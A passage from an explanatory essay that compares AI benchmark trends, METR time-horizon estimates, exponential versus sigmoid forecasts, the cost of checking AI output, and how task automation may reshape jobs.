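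| Test | Change in success rate | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey, 1.5-hour tasks | 60% to 71% | May 2024 to August 2025 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 2 to 4 hours | 23% to 46% | March to October 2026 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, 4 to 8 hours | 13% to 35% | March to October 2026 | 2.2 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 41.3% | October 2025 to November 2026 | 3.1 |
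| GDPval | 47.6% to 83% | September 2025 to March 2026 | 3.4 |

All the later gains are more than four times as large as the survey's. The comparison is rough, because agents in the other tests use files and tools to produce finished work, while the survey's models wrote one short answer without help. AI companies have also worked hard to train agents for that kind of work. Success rates on the survey's tasks might improve more slowly, but 0.41 a year no longer looks like a particularly fast scenario.

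Anthropic's internal data also suggests that progress has sped up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at the company from August to October 2026 and found that an index of its models' capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the survey's yearly gain had sped up by the same factor in October 2025, models would reach 93% success on a task of median length around the start of 2028, compared with the start of 2030 at the old pace.

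METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

How long the faster pace can last depends on its cause. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though it is very unsure of that figure. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Spending can't keep accelerating indefinitely, but AI that speeds up AI research could keep the pace high or raise it further. METR saw no major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but with little confidence.

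### Exponential growth or a plateau?

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated METR's trend and predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. METR prefers an exponential trend because it fits the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential. It rejects an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

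Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In their fit, growth began to slow on 6 June 2025, the curve's inflection point. Their curve had a much smaller average error than METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. Ge, Bastani and Bastani minimised errors in minutes, which gives the few longest horizons most of the weight, while METR minimised errors on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally.

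The sigmoid also implies a ceiling of less than five hours, because a sigmoid reaches half its maximum at the inflection point and GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes two months after that point. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 12 hours, and it was still more than seven hours after Barry's corrections.

Ge and colleagues' second model multiplies two sigmoids, one for the abilities of base models and one for the reasoning that developers have trained into models since 2024. Base abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. They proved that a product of several such curves, with inflection points spread over time, grows roughly exponentially until the last inflection point and then levels off. On this view, METR's straight line on a logarithmic chart reflects a series of separate breakthroughs,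 and the exponential growth will end if the breakthroughs stop.

The second model's forecast stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. The flattening hasn't appeared. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Ge and colleagues could still explain this by adding a third breakthrough to their model, which makes it hard to refute. They present it as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not as a rigorous forecast. It does illustrate that METR's trend depends on new sources of improvement continuing to arrive in time.

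A plateau in the horizon would also matter less on a shallow curve. If the 50% horizon stopped growing at ten hours, AI would succeed on 12% of 100-hour tasks with a slope of −2 and 43% with a slope of −0.27.

### Slow growth at 80% success

Naam objects that forecasts based on benchmarks don't match what companies see in their own work. The original forecast behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, put the current 80% horizon more than 100 times higher than he finds in the companies' records. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either that scenario or METR's trend implies. But he also notes that the gap would soon close if growth were exponential. A 100-fold difference is about seven doublings, which would take about two years at 3.6 months each.

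How quickly the 80% horizon appears to grow depends on the estimated slope. OpenAI's success rates for its two bands of task length imply that the 50% horizon grew from 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 10 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. Extending the same two curves to 80% success gives horizons of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, a doubling time of about 19 months. The 80% horizon grew more slowly because the estimated slope flattened from −2.3 to −1.5.

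That flattening is uncertain because it is based on only two bands. If the true slope was −1.9 in both months, the same gains in success would have made both horizons about four times longer, a doubling every three and a half months, in line with METR's trend. Naam may be right that benchmarks overstate how long a task AI can do reliably at work, but these data are too limited to show that reliable horizons are growing slowly.

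### The cost of checking

An AI that fails a third of the time can still save a lot of work if checking its answers is quick. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours to write. An AI drafts it at negligible cost, and the person spends two hours checking the draft. If the draft is good, they use it. Otherwise, they write the report themselves. The expected time is 2 hours + 10 hours × the failure rate.

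On the survey's frontier curve for August 2025, AI succeeds on 66% of ten-hour tasks, so the person's expected time is 5.4 hours, a saving of nearly half. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of −2, close to the best on METR's suite at that time, succeeds on 20% of ten-hour tasks. The expected time is then ten hours, which saves nothing. The steeper curve gives a shorter expected time on a ten-minute task with two minutes of checking: 3 minutes, compared with 4.3 minutes on the survey's curve.

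The person can't safely stop checking until much later. If a bad report that slips through takes 40 hours to fix, skipping the check loses an average of 40 hours × the failure rate. Skipping therefore saves time overall only when the failure rate is below 6.7%. At the survey's rate of progress, AI would reach that level on ten-hour tasks in mid-2030, five years after it began saving the person nearly half the work. At the rate of progress on METR's tasks, the steep agent would go from 20% to 93.3% success in about 20 months.

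The example assumes that a failed draft is worthless, which understates the value of the survey's rejected answers. At least 90% of all answers scored 4 or higher, and 60% scored 7 or higher, so about three-quarters or more of the rejected answers were useful after edits. The example also assumes that two hours of checking finds every fault, which is too optimistic. It leaves out the time people spend helping an agent while it works, as OpenAI's researchers often did on longer tasks.

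METR has proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that counts costs directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent is cheaper, and above it the person is.

METR tested the idea on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly 16 hours, or about $2,500, for each one-percent gain in speed. Six AI models, each given up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 improved speed by about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. The results are rough and cover one task, but the method doesn't require a pass mark or an estimate of the task's length, so the slope of the success-duration curve doesn't affect it.

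### From tasks to jobs

Email shows why a high success rate on short tasks isn't enough to automate them. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that most emails take less than an hour to write, well within the horizon of the best models at the time, yet people still wrote them. To answer a message about a job offer, an AI would have to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. To follow up on a project, it might need to know what was said in an earlier conversation. A company could easily give it access to calendars, but recording conversations raises privacy and security problems, and people may not accept it.

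The survey avoided this problem by giving the AI everything it needed. In real workplaces, Mertens and colleagues note, the "last-mile" costs of putting AI to work may be substantial, especially for smaller firms. A firm pays these costs before it saves any time and has to spread them over the tasks that the AI does well enough, which are mostly short ones if the curve is steep. On a shallow curve, the AI can help with tasks of nearly every length, so the firm can recover the costs over more hours of work, but it has to keep paying people to check the results.

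Most jobs combine written tasks with physical work or dealing with people. Mertens and colleagues therefore expect firms to reorganise many jobs instead of eliminating them, with AI doing some of the tasks and workers the rest. Wages could rise or fall, depending on how much expertise the automated tasks required and how they fit with the rest of the job. The remaining work may be more skilled and better paid if AI takes over the routine tasks, but more people can do it if AI takes over the expert ones.

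Mertens and colleagues expect a rising tide to give workers and governments several years to adapt, because AI is unlikely to go from poor to better than human on a large group of tasks within a year. They also warn that workers can't protect themselves by moving to other written tasks, since AI's success is rising on all of them. The estimate of several years depends on the yearly gain of 0.41. At the rate agents have improved on other tests since August 2025, success on a given kind of task would go from 50% to 95% in about 10 to 20 months.
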